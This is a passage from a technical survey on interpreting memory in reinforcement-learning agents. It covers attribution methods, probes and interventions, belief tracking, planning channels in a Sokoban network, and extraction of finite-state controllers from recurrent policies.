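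Unrecorded variables are a problem here too. Matsson and colleagues assume that the records contain everything that directly influenced a decision, but acknowledge that this may not be true. They suggest that differences between institutions and doctors may explain why MRI scans are so hard to predict. If some clinics order more scans than others, a patient's earlier scans indicate which kind of clinic the patient attends, so they would help predict the next scan even if no doctor looked at them.

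A model with more history can also do worse because it is harder to train. In the sepsis data, a recurrent decision tree given the complete history scored 0.770, while the ordinary network given only current measurements scored 0.841. A comparison is therefore most informative when the models are similar apart from how much history they receive.

Leaving out history can also make it harder to estimate later, from old records, how well a different policy would have worked. Analysts often make this estimate by multiplying the predicted probabilities of each patient's recorded decisions and weighting the patient by the inverse of that product. Ten decisions with a predicted probability of 0.9 each give a weight of about 3, while ten at 0.6 give a weight of about 165, and a few patients can then dominate the result. In the arthritis data, these weights grew much faster when the model received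 little history.

### Which past step mattered?

If the past affected an action, we can look for the responsible step by replacing one past observation at a time:

effect of step t = D(h, h with oₜ replaced)

Replacing "left" with "right" has an effect of 1 on the action at the junction. Replacing one of the "corridor" observations with a blank that leaves the memory unchanged has an effect of 0. The choice of replacement matters, since a blank image may disrupt a network's output simply because the training data contained none.

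This method can also miss steps that duplicate each other. Suppose a second sign in the corridor always agrees with the first, and the agent can use either. If we blank out either sign alone, the agent can use the other and still turn correctly, so neither sign appears to have an effect.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation, avoid this problem. They start with all past observations hidden and reveal them one by one in a random order. The score of a step is the average change in the action's probability when that step appears, over all possible orders. As a formula,

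φₜ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of steps, S is any set of steps without t, and v(S) is the probability of the action when only the steps in S are visible.

Suppose both signs read "right", and an agent turns right with probability 0.3 if it sees neither sign. Whichever sign is added first raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each sign comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of ½ × 0.7 = 0.35, and the two scores add up to the full change of 0.7.

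The number of sets grows quickly with the length of the history. A history of 20 steps has about a million, so in practice the method has to sample the sets or group the steps. TimeSHAP, which Bento, Saleiro and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes such scores for recurrent networks and puts the oldest steps into a single group when they matter little. The later WindowSHAP divides the history into windows and scores each window. Grouping reduces the computation, but a group's score can't show which step within it mattered.

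### Gradients through the memory

A method that takes less computation is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each past observation changed slightly. One backward pass through the memory gives the gradient for every step. Greydanus and colleagues, by contrast, made their saliency maps by changing only the newest frame.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, turn these gradients into a measure called recall density. Their agents estimate a value Q for each action a, based on the memory's summary ŝₙ of the history up to step n. The density of step t is

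δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∇ₒₜ Q(ŝₙ, a)‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∇ₒᵢ Q(ŝₙ, a)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. The denominator is the total over all steps, so the densities add up to 1. Since runs differ in length, Wang, He and colleagues rescale time to run from 0 to 1 before averaging over many runs. They define a similar measure for action probabilities.

As an example, take a history of three steps in which each observation is a single number. Suppose the values of the two actions are

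Q(left) = 0.6o₁ + 0.1o₂ + 0.5o₃

Q(right) = −0.2o₁ + 0.1o₂ − 0.5o₃

The gradients are the coefficients of the observations. Their absolute values add up to 0.8 for step 1, 0.2 for step 2 and 1.0 for step 3, or 2.0 in total. Dividing each step's sum by this total gives recall densities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

The second observation has a density of 0.1 but can never change the agent's preference, because it adds the same amount to both values and so cancels out of their difference, 0.8o₁ + o₃. The densities are also relative, so they would be the same if all the factors were a hundred times smaller.

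### How trained agents use the past

POPGym Arcade, the benchmark in Wang, He and colleagues' paper, has ten simple video games, including Battleship, Minesweeper and cart-pole. Each comes in a full and a partial version with the same rules and rewards, and each version has three levels of difficulty and two image sizes, making 120 environments in total. In the full version of Battleship, the agent sees the results of all its earlier shots, but in the partial version it sees a result only while the cursor is on that square. An agent that remembers everything can reconstruct the full version from the partial one, so the best possible score is the same in both.

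The researchers trained agents with seven types of memory, including a transformer and several recurrent networks, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The agents could also bypass the memory and use the current image directly. The study uses two measures to separate the effects of memory on performance:

observability gap = return with memory, full version − return with memory, partial version

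memory bias = return with memory, full version − return without memory, full version

A large gap suggests that the agent struggles to reconstruct the missing information. A negative bias means that the memory, which the agent doesn't need, reduces performance. The results for the easiest level of Battleship illustrate this. LRU and MinGRU are types of recurrent network.

| Agent | Return, full | Return, partial | Gap | Bias |
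|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | – |
| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

From the two definitions, it follows that

return with memory, partial version = return without memory, full version + bias − gap

Two types of memory can therefore get almost the same return for different reasons. Over all partial versions, a Gated Delta Net (GDN), another recurrent network, had an average return of 0.469 and MinGRU had 0.471. But the GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 more negative, so the two differences almost exactly cancelled out. The GDN was apparently better at reconstructing the missing information, but its memory made training harder or had some other drawback.

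The measures can also help choose the size of a network. In Battleship and Minesweeper, a larger memory state tended to reduce the gap, while too many layers of memory made the bias worse.

Neither measure is reliable on its own. In Tetris, agents with memory scored about −0.99 with both full and partial information, so their gap was close to 0 only because they failed in both cases. In the hardest setting of Battleship, the LRU agent earned 0.47 with full information and 0.60 with partial information. Extra information can't in principle make the task harder, so the negative gap must come from training or from differences between the images.

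#### Value from irrelevant history

In the full versions, the current image contains everything that matters for future rewards, so the recall density should be concentrated at the end of the history. But Wang, He and colleagues found that images from the first two-thirds of a run considerably influenced the estimated values in every game and with every type of memory, which they call "value smearing". Unfinished training is an unlikely explanation, because the training curves of the agents they examined most closely had levelled off.

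The effect also appeared with two other training methods, which were tested on fewer environments. It appeared in cart-pole even when the agent had to predict only the immediate reward, so the difficulty of predicting distant rewards can't be the only cause.

Despite smearing, a network may estimate values in normal runs just as accurately from a mixture of old and new images as from the newest one, because successive images contain much of the same information. But the estimates then depend on the usual relationship between the images, and may fail when that relationship changes.

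One way to test whether a past observation mattered is to add noise to a single image in a recorded run and recalculate the agent's later values and actions. Because the later images stay the same, any change must come through the memory. In the reported examples, one noisy image could change which action the agent preferred, and in cart-pole this could still happen 50 and 100 steps later.

Noise might simply confuse the part of the network that processes images, so they also shuffled the first few images of a run without altering them. This also changed later values and actions, with LRU in Battleship and Minesweeper and with a transformer in cart-pole. The agents' memory was therefore sensitive to an unusual order of familiar images. These examples show that an odd observation can disturb an agent long afterwards, but not how often this happens. In a live run, a changed action would also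 change what the agent sees next, which could correct the error or make it worse.

Wang, He and colleagues suggest that smearing may be one reason for the negative memory bias, but have not proved it. They mostly report results for the full versions because they know which past images should be irrelevant there. In the partial versions, some old images do matter, so it is harder to tell a mistake from useful memory. They also warn against treating their results as a ranking of memory types. They compared networks with memory states of similar size, and the order might change if they matched the number of parameters or training time instead. They did not test language models or agents that learn a model of their environment.

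### Does a gradient show real influence?

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while the past usually differs in larger ways. Suppose the corridor agent codes "left" as x = 1 and "right" as x = −1, and stores

m = tanh(10x)

Changing the sign from "left" to "right" changes the memory from about 1 to about −1 and reverses the turn. But a recall density based on the gradient would give the sign almost no weight, because tanh levels off near 1 and −1, which makes the gradient at x = 1 less than one ten-millionth.

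A gradient can also overstate how much an input matters. If an agent is very sensitive to a pixel that is always black during normal runs, the gradient for that pixel is large, but the pixel never explains a difference between two actions. A gradient can also reflect a change in the values of all actions that leaves the agent's preference the same, as with the second observation in the three-step example. For this reason, Wang, He and colleagues subtracted the average value of all actions when they measured the effects of noise.

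A large gradient is therefore a reason to test a step by replacing its observation with another realistic one. Doing this for every step of a 500-step run takes 500 tests, while one backward pass gives all the gradients. A practical compromise is to test the steps with the largest gradients and a random sample of the others, since selecting by gradient alone would always miss a step like the sign in the tanh example.

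## What does the agent hold in its memory?

Replacing past observations can show which of them mattered, but not what the agent has kept from them. To find that out, researchers compare the memory state with facts they already know, such as the text on a sign. Studies of trained agents have mainly found unfinished plans and information about the environment's hidden state.

### Probing and intervention

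A probe is a simple model that reads one quantity from the memory state. To train one for the corridor, we record the memory vector m in many runs, label each vector with the text on the sign, and fit weights w and a constant c so that

w · m + c

is positive after "left" and negative after "right". We then test the probe on new runs. A linear probe like this one only adds up weighted units, so if it succeeds, the memory contains the information in a simple form. A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself from raw traces of the history, so its success reveals less about the agent.

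Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the agent uses what the probe reads. Suppose the memory has two units, both 1 after a "left" sign and −1 after a "right" sign, but only the second affects the turn. A probe that reads the first unit is always correct. Yet after a "left" sign, the agent still turns left if we set the first unit to −1, and turns right only if we set the second to −1.

This kind of test is an intervention. We change the memory so that the probe's reading changes, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The smallest change that moves the reading w · m to a chosen value α is

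m′ = m + w (α − w · m) / ‖w‖²

For example, if w = (3, 4) and m = (1, 0), the reading is w · m = 3. To raise it to 13, we add 10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (1.2, 1.6), which gives m′ = (2.2, 1.6). Changing the memory along w tests one quantity, whereas swapping the whole memory between two runs shows only that something in it matters.

An intervention needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network. Researchers often use random directions for this. An intervention that has no effect is only weak evidence that the agent ignores the quantity, because the network may hold a second copy of it elsewhere.

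### Beliefs about the hidden state

An agent that cannot see the full state could act optimally on its belief about that state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* examines whether recurrent networks learn to track beliefs when trained only to estimate the value of actions. The tasks include T-mazes with corridors of length 50 and 100, and a mountain walk in which the agent senses only its approximate altitude. During training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between memory and belief, which measures in bits how much can be learned about one from the other.

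In the 50-step maze, an agent that remembers everything always knows its exact state. An optimal agent visits all 102 states equally often, so the mutual information is at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. During training, the return rose with the mutual information (correlation 0.82).

Most of these bits are irrelevant to the turn. The agent's position accounts for log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 of them and the side of the treasure for only 1, so a memory could hold 5.67 bits without recording the side. The networks probably tracked position because they had to estimate discounted returns, which depend on the distance to the treasure. In our corridor, the agent with the two-valued memory succeeds every time, though it holds only 0.88 of a possible 3.20 bits.

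The study also included variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the memory contained more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, even long after the policy had become optimal. This suggests that training favours the parts of the belief that affect the return. But the study measured only correlations and didn't test the effect of changing the memory.

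#### Does the memory match the belief exactly?

Mutual information also can't show whether the memory contains more than the belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training one network to convert memory states into beliefs and another to do the reverse. It measures the error of each conversion, and how much the return changes when the actions come from the converted states. If both conversions work well, the memory and the belief are equivalent for the task.

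One of their tasks was a bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that pay out with fixed but unknown probabilities. The belief depends only on how often each arm has paid out and how often it has not. If the memory also records the order of these results, we can compute the belief from the memory, but we can't recover the order from the belief. The corridor agent's memory, by contrast, doesn't count cells, so we can't compute the full belief from it.

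Kuo and colleagues' standard agents, recurrent networks trained only on rewards, earned close to the best possible return in the bandits and in most versions of the Tiger problem. But the beliefs did not accurately determine the states of the agents' recurrent layers. An agent can therefore act almost optimally while its memory differs from a belief.

In the two-armed bandit, converting memory to belief worked fairly well even for untrained recurrent layers. Such a layer can keep an unnecessarily detailed record of the history, from which a powerful converter can work out the belief. Successful conversion alone is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to track beliefs.

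Kuo and colleagues also trained agents whose memory had to predict the next observation and reward. These agents had a small layer that matched the belief more closely, which helped them in a harder bandit with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays the number of the good arm divided by ten, so it pays at most 1 but identifies the good arm. The standard agents learned to try the eleventh arm first but didn't use this information consistently, while the predictive agents learned the optimal policy.

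#### What a linear memory can represent

Many recent memory networks use a linear update, because it makes training faster:

mₜ = A mₜ₋₁ + φ(xₜ)

Here A is a matrix and φ turns the newest input xₜ into a vector. Bayes' rule is not linear, but Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that this linear memory can track a belief exactly in some environments if it stores logarithms of probabilities.

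The Tiger problem is a simple case in which the agent needs to remember only one number, the log odds that the tiger is behind the left door, because the tiger stays behind the same door. If each noise comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.7, a noise from the left adds log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 to the log odds, and a noise from the right subtracts the same amount. Starting from even odds, three noises from the left and one from the right give log odds of 1.69, so the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.84.

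The same idea works if the state moves in a fixed way and no two states lead to the same next state. The memory then needs one number per state:

wₜ = P wₜ₋₁ + log(probability of the new observation in each state)

The matrix P moves each number to the state that comes next. If actions affect the movement, P depends on the action.

If the state sometimes jumps unexpectedly, with a small probability proportional to ε, the agent has to give old evidence less weight over time. Zhao and colleagues multiply the first term by 1 − δ and the second by δ. They prove that, with a suitable δ, the probability that the largest number belongs to the wrong state is at most about κε log(1/ε) in the long run, where κ is a constant. The exact belief's error shrinks at the same rate.

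But the numbers in this memory no longer give the correct probabilities. In the Tiger problem, if the log odds start at 0, they can never rise above 0.85, even after a hundred noises from the left. Converting them into a probability gives at most 0.7, although the true belief might be close to 1. So a memory can identify the right state without directly showing how certain the agent should be.

These proofs concern memories the researchers constructed, and training may not find them. In a game with 12 positions on a ring, a standard linear memory needed 256 units to match a 12-unit trainable version of the constructed memory. Agents with either one earned less than agents that started with the constructed memory. The proofs also assume nearly deterministic transitions, although in a very random environment old observations may be of little use anyway.

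#### Beliefs in transformers

An observer who wants to predict agents with memory has to infer their memory states. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each agent's memory state, explaining at least 99.2% of the variation in these beliefs. Separate beliefs also require fewer numbers than a joint belief. If one agent has three memory states and the other has six combinations of memory state and latest action, a joint belief needs 3 × 6 − 1 = 17 numbers, while two separate beliefs need 2 + 5 = 7.

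Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way from what would be expected without the change to what fitted the new belief. The intervention did not work well for every process they tried. The choice of layer also matters, as *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a match with the belief in a transformer's final layer but not in its intermediate ones.

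Evidence from a more complex game is weaker. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a transformer on over two million simulated poker hands. A probe identified the rank of a player's hand with about 98% accuracy, but the rank follows directly from that player's cards and the shared cards. The probability of winning also depends on the opponents' hidden cards, and the probe's readings of it had a correlation of only 0.59 with estimates from simulations. The researchers did not test the readings with interventions.

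All of these transformers learned to predict sequences, not to choose actions for reward. Even for an agent, a decoded belief would explain only part of its behaviour. An agent that obeys the sign in the corridor and one that does the opposite can have the same belief at the junction, and the same probe could decode it in both. To explain why they turn different ways, we also need to know how each network converts its belief into an action.

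### Plans in a game with nothing hidden

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Since the whole board is visible, memory adds no information about it, and some optimal policy is Markovian. But finding the best move can take a lot of computation, and a network can do only a limited amount per step.

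In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, that plays this game well. The version that later studies examined has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. The network learns from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure.

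Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory. They trained one linear probe to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, but they did far better than probes given the raw board.

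Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often with several growing at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions matched its later moves better and better over the 15 extra ticks.

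To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% with random weights of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the success rates were 56% to 81% with the probe's weights and 4% to 32% with random ones.

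*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used a harder test, measuring how often a change in memory had the intended effect on the agent's behaviour in standard difficult levels. The first column of results shows how well each probe predicted the future, measured by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The last column counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternative choices worked.

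| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Intended effect, average | Intended effect, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted the future slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing the next-box reading rarely affected what the agent did. The memory contains information about the next box, but the agent may not use it in the form that the probe reads.

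Differences in method may explain why the low score for the agent's direction seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' results. Bush and colleagues changed several squares at once in levels where both routes led to a solution, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square. The memory of the other squares still contained the old plan, which may have weakened the effect. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead.

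### Pacing to gain time

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it mostly does this to gain time for planning, even though each step incurs a small penalty. They collected 13,702 such cycles and found that most began in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can still make it unsolvable.

At the start of a cycle, the plan that the probe read from memory had a prediction score of 51, compared with 68 at similar times outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a single cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least the next 30 steps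 in at least 60% of levels.

In another experiment, the network was retrained with an extra action for standing still, which was penalised less than moving. The agent replaced many of its circular walks with waiting. Some cycles remained, and a few of them may be accidents.

After a cycle, the board is exactly as it was before, but the agent can now make a different move because its computation has advanced. The policy is therefore non-Markovian even relative to the full state. The distance D between the action probabilities for the histories before and after the cycle can be large. A plan that was incomplete on the first visit and more complete on the second would explain this difference. Past observations don't explain it, because everything the agent saw earlier about the level is still visible.

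So when a plot shows a split arrow, sorting the visits by how long the agent has had to plan may separate the two actions, even if sorting them by past events does not.

### How the network extends a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced these plans to individual channels of one DRC network. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 represent future paths. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent plans to push a box to the right from that square. Some channels represent moves in the near future and others represent later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.

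The researchers then erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute their values from a recent observation. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. The share fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Since every observation shows the whole board, the drop came mainly from losing the results of computation in earlier steps.

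The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from its own value and those of its neighbours. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 9, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 8. In a simplified version of the network, the "right" channel first becomes active at squares 1 and 8. One kernel then extends the path forward from square 1 by one square per update, while another extends it backward from square 8. After three updates, the forward path covers squares 1 to 4 and the backward path covers squares 5 to 8, which completes the plan. Extending the path only forward would take seven updates.

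Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another, which lets a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight where possible. At obstacles, the channels receive negative values, and the extension kernels spread these back along the path. This removes the last part of a blocked path so that another can take its place. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

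The study also shows how a plan becomes an action, which decoding a belief does not explain. Four channels extract the planned move at the agent's own square, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the network's final layers read it. Changing the second four produced one of the intended alternative actions in 99.7% of cases. Changing the channels for the agent's path did so in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe, so the earlier score was low partly because of the probe itself.

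As a further check, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4, which should help the network maintain longer paths. The modified network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans by their expected value and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues saw it abandon blocked routes and took this as a sign that it evaluates its plans. The 2024 study found no stored value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. The later findings may explain both results, since paths can compete through the strength of their activity without the network scoring each complete plan.

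### How far these findings reach

These methods depend on knowing what to look for. In Sokoban, squares and directions are natural guesses, and the rest of each run supplies the correct labels. A probe for directions cannot reveal a quantity that researchers did not expect. Even after the researchers inspected all 96 channels, 21 had no clear meaning. Comparing a memory with the exact belief requires a known list of hidden states and their probabilities, which is practical only for small tasks.

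The DRC's memory is also relatively easy to interpret, because it has the same layout as the board and the network has only 1.29 million parameters. The detailed account of its channels comes from one trained network, although the researchers found similar patterns in four others. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man. They also report them in a Sokoban agent without recurrent memory, so a network can form a plan within a single step. They leave open whether an agent with a more general design would learn to plan in other environments.

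## Can the memory be reduced to a machine that a person can read?

A recurrent network's memory can take an enormous number of values, but many of them may lead to the same behaviour. Merging these values may give a finite-state controller small enough to draw on a page, like the two-node controller for the corridor, with nodes L and R.

### Which histories need separate nodes?

Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if the policy acts the same way after both, whatever happens next:

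π(a | hc) = π(a | h′c) for every action a and every continuation c

Here c is any sequence of further steps that can follow both histories, and hc is the history h followed by c. This condition is stricter than D = 0, which concerns only one step. D is 0 in the second cell of the corridor, but the two histories are not equivalent, because the continuation "corridor, junction" ends in a left turn after one history and a right turn after the other.

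Histories that are not equivalent must lead to different memory nodes, because a machine that reaches the same node after two histories will act the same way from then on. One node per equivalence class, or group of equivalent histories, is enough because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same step follows both. The smallest exact machine therefore has as many nodes as there are equivalence classes. This result is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory.

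The corridor has three classes of history: the empty history before the sign, histories that begin with "left", and histories that begin with "right". The number of cells the agent has passed makes no difference. Two nodes, L and R, are enough because the empty history doesn't need its own node. Every run starts with a sign that never appears again, so no continuation can follow both the empty history and a later one. The machine can start in either node without affecting its behaviour, since the sign determines the next node.

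Some policies have no finite machine. Suppose the corridor can contain any number of signs, and the agent turns left if more of them read "left" than "right", and otherwise turns right. Let d be the number of "left" signs minus the number of "right" signs so far. If d is 5 after one history and 3 after another, four more "right" signs change d to 1 and −1, so the agent turns left in the first case and right in the second. For any two values of d, some sequence of further signs makes the agent turn different ways, so there are infinitely many classes. If the corridor has at most 20 signs, 41 nodes are enough, one for each value of d from −20 to 20. If the turn depends only on whether d is divisible by three, three nodes are enough for any number of signs.

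### Moore and Mealy machines

Finite-state controllers come in two common forms. In a Moore machine, the observation moves the machine to a new memory state, and each memory state has a fixed action:

mₜ = δ(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = λ(mₜ)

In a Mealy machine, the action depends on both the memory node and the current observation:

aₜ = λ(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

mₜ = δ(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The corridor's two nodes form a Mealy machine, since in the same node the agent can go forward or turn, depending on what it sees. A Moore machine needs four states: two for going forward (one for each sign), one for turning left and one for turning right.

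The number of states in a Moore machine can overstate how much an agent remembers. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* that a single Mealy node can represent a policy for which a Moore machine generally needs one state per action.

### Extracting a machine from a trained network

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced a method that turns a trained recurrent network into a Moore machine in six steps:

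1. **Record runs.** Run the network and save its memory at every step, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. **Train two autoencoders.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed version is a code made up only of the values −1, 0 and 1. One autoencoder learns to code the memory and the other the features.
3. **Insert them.** Place both autoencoders inside the original network, so that its memory and features pass through these codes at every step.
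4. **Fine-tune.** If performance has dropped, train the modified network to give the same action probabilities as the original on the recorded runs.
5. **Tabulate.** Run the modified network again and list every memory code, observation code and transition that occurs.
6. **Minimise.** Merge equivalent memory codes with a standard algorithm, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

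The second step has a technical difficulty, because the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues therefore calculate gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged. They also use the activation function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which has a slope of 0 at x = 0, so the code value 0 is easier to learn than with an ordinary tanh.

A code with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, but only those that occur in the runs become states. Minimising then removes distinctions that don't affect behaviour. If a network in the corridor also kept track of its place, the table would have ten states, one for each combination of place and sign. Minimising would merge the four forward states after "left" into one and the four after "right" into another, leaving the Moore machine with four states.

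#### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first used tasks for which they knew the smallest possible machine. In one group of tasks, the environment switches among four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. In the version called Amnesia, the agent needs only the current observation; in Blind, it needs only a count of the steps; in Tracker, it needs both observations and memory. They tried four combinations of code sizes for each version, and the method found the smallest machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, a Tracker machine with 98% accuracy had 50 states instead of 10.

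The second group was the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. With a memory code of 16 units, the method found the smallest possible machine for six of them. The exception was the rule that accepts a string if the difference between its numbers of ones and zeros is divisible by three. Three states are enough for this rule, but the extracted machine had 11. The original network was only 99% accurate, so the extra states may partly reflect its mistakes.

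The size of the code also affected the machine. For one grammar, a 16-unit code produced a machine with 4 states and no errors, while an 8-unit code produced one with 115 states and 96% accuracy. A large machine is weak evidence that the policy is complicated, because a slightly inaccurate code can also add many states.

#### Atari games

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to agents that play six Atari games. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest of these if several tied.

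| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states before minimising | Memory states after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Pong machine plays perfectly with three memory states, one for each action. A given observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the agent doesn't use its memory. As a Mealy machine, it would have a single state.

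By contrast, the machines for the Freeway and Bowling agents have only one observation symbol, so what is on the screen has no effect on the agents' actions. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent takes a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play.

The other three machines use both memory and observations. Koul and colleagues did not try to work out what each state and observation meant, and considered this difficult even for moderately complex policies.

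### What minimising can hide

Minimising the machine preserves the agent's behaviour, but not necessarily the meaning of its memory states. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that a single state in the minimal Pong machine covered frames from very different game situations that happened to require the same response. They could not work out what role each state played in the agent's strategy.

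They therefore start from the large machine, as it was before step 6, and simplify only the drawing. They replace each chain of states without branches with a single arrow labelled with the number of steps, and merge multiple arrows between the same two states. They also unroll loops that the agent goes through only once per visit and shorten the periods at the start and end when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

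To find out what determines the choice at a decision point, Danesh and colleagues take two observations, o₁ and o₂, that lead to different branches. They then calculate how much each pixel i contributes to the difference:

Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

Here f is the value, just before rounding, of a feature whose code differs between the two observations, and Sᵢ is the contribution of pixel i.

In the Pong example, reducing a machine with more than 380 states left one decision point. The agent reached it once per round and then followed one of three loops. The two observations at that point were almost identical. The ball started in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each. The pixels that mattered most were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, and that pattern alone would look like sensible play.

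Danesh and colleagues suspected that this choice had no strategic value, so they tested it by pruning the machine. They removed one branch at a time, sent the machine down the most common branch instead, and kept the change if the score did not fall by more than a threshold. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving fixed sequences of actions that used no observations.

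Koul and colleagues found that Pong needs no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found that it needs no observations. These findings can both be true because both studies used deterministic versions of the game. If the agent always acts the same way, each frame appears at a predictable step, so the agent can choose its action from either the frame or the step number. The machine has 3 states if it uses the frame and 271 if it counts steps.

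Pruning also changes the policy. A pruned machine shows what is enough to play the game, but it no longer describes the original Pong agent, whose choice of loop did depend on the ball.

In two simple control tasks with random starts, the pruned machines were easy to understand. The cart-pole machine has two decision points. It pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the velocity and angle meet a condition for switching back. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm by applying torque at the middle joint, the pruned machine alternates the direction of the torque to build momentum. A smaller machine can be harder to read. The minimal Acrobot machine had three states, one fewer than the pruned one, but Danesh and colleagues could not describe clearly how it worked.

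The approach was less successful in less predictable tasks. The machine for an agent that landed a spacecraft had 1,426 states and 195 decision points, and pruning removed only 11 of the decision points. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs mostly went through different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method was inadequate or the networks had memorised many separate sequences of actions.

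Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, had a similar problem with a controller that holds an underwater platform in place against currents stronger than its thrusters. The minimised machine was too large to give any insight, so they kept only the states that occurred under many different patterns of current. In about 70% of test runs, the platform cycled between some of these states, each of which used a thruster at its limit. This selection reveals a common pattern but leaves out any state that matters only in an unusual current. They acknowledge that they still can't fully understand the network.

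### Learning a machine from questions and samples

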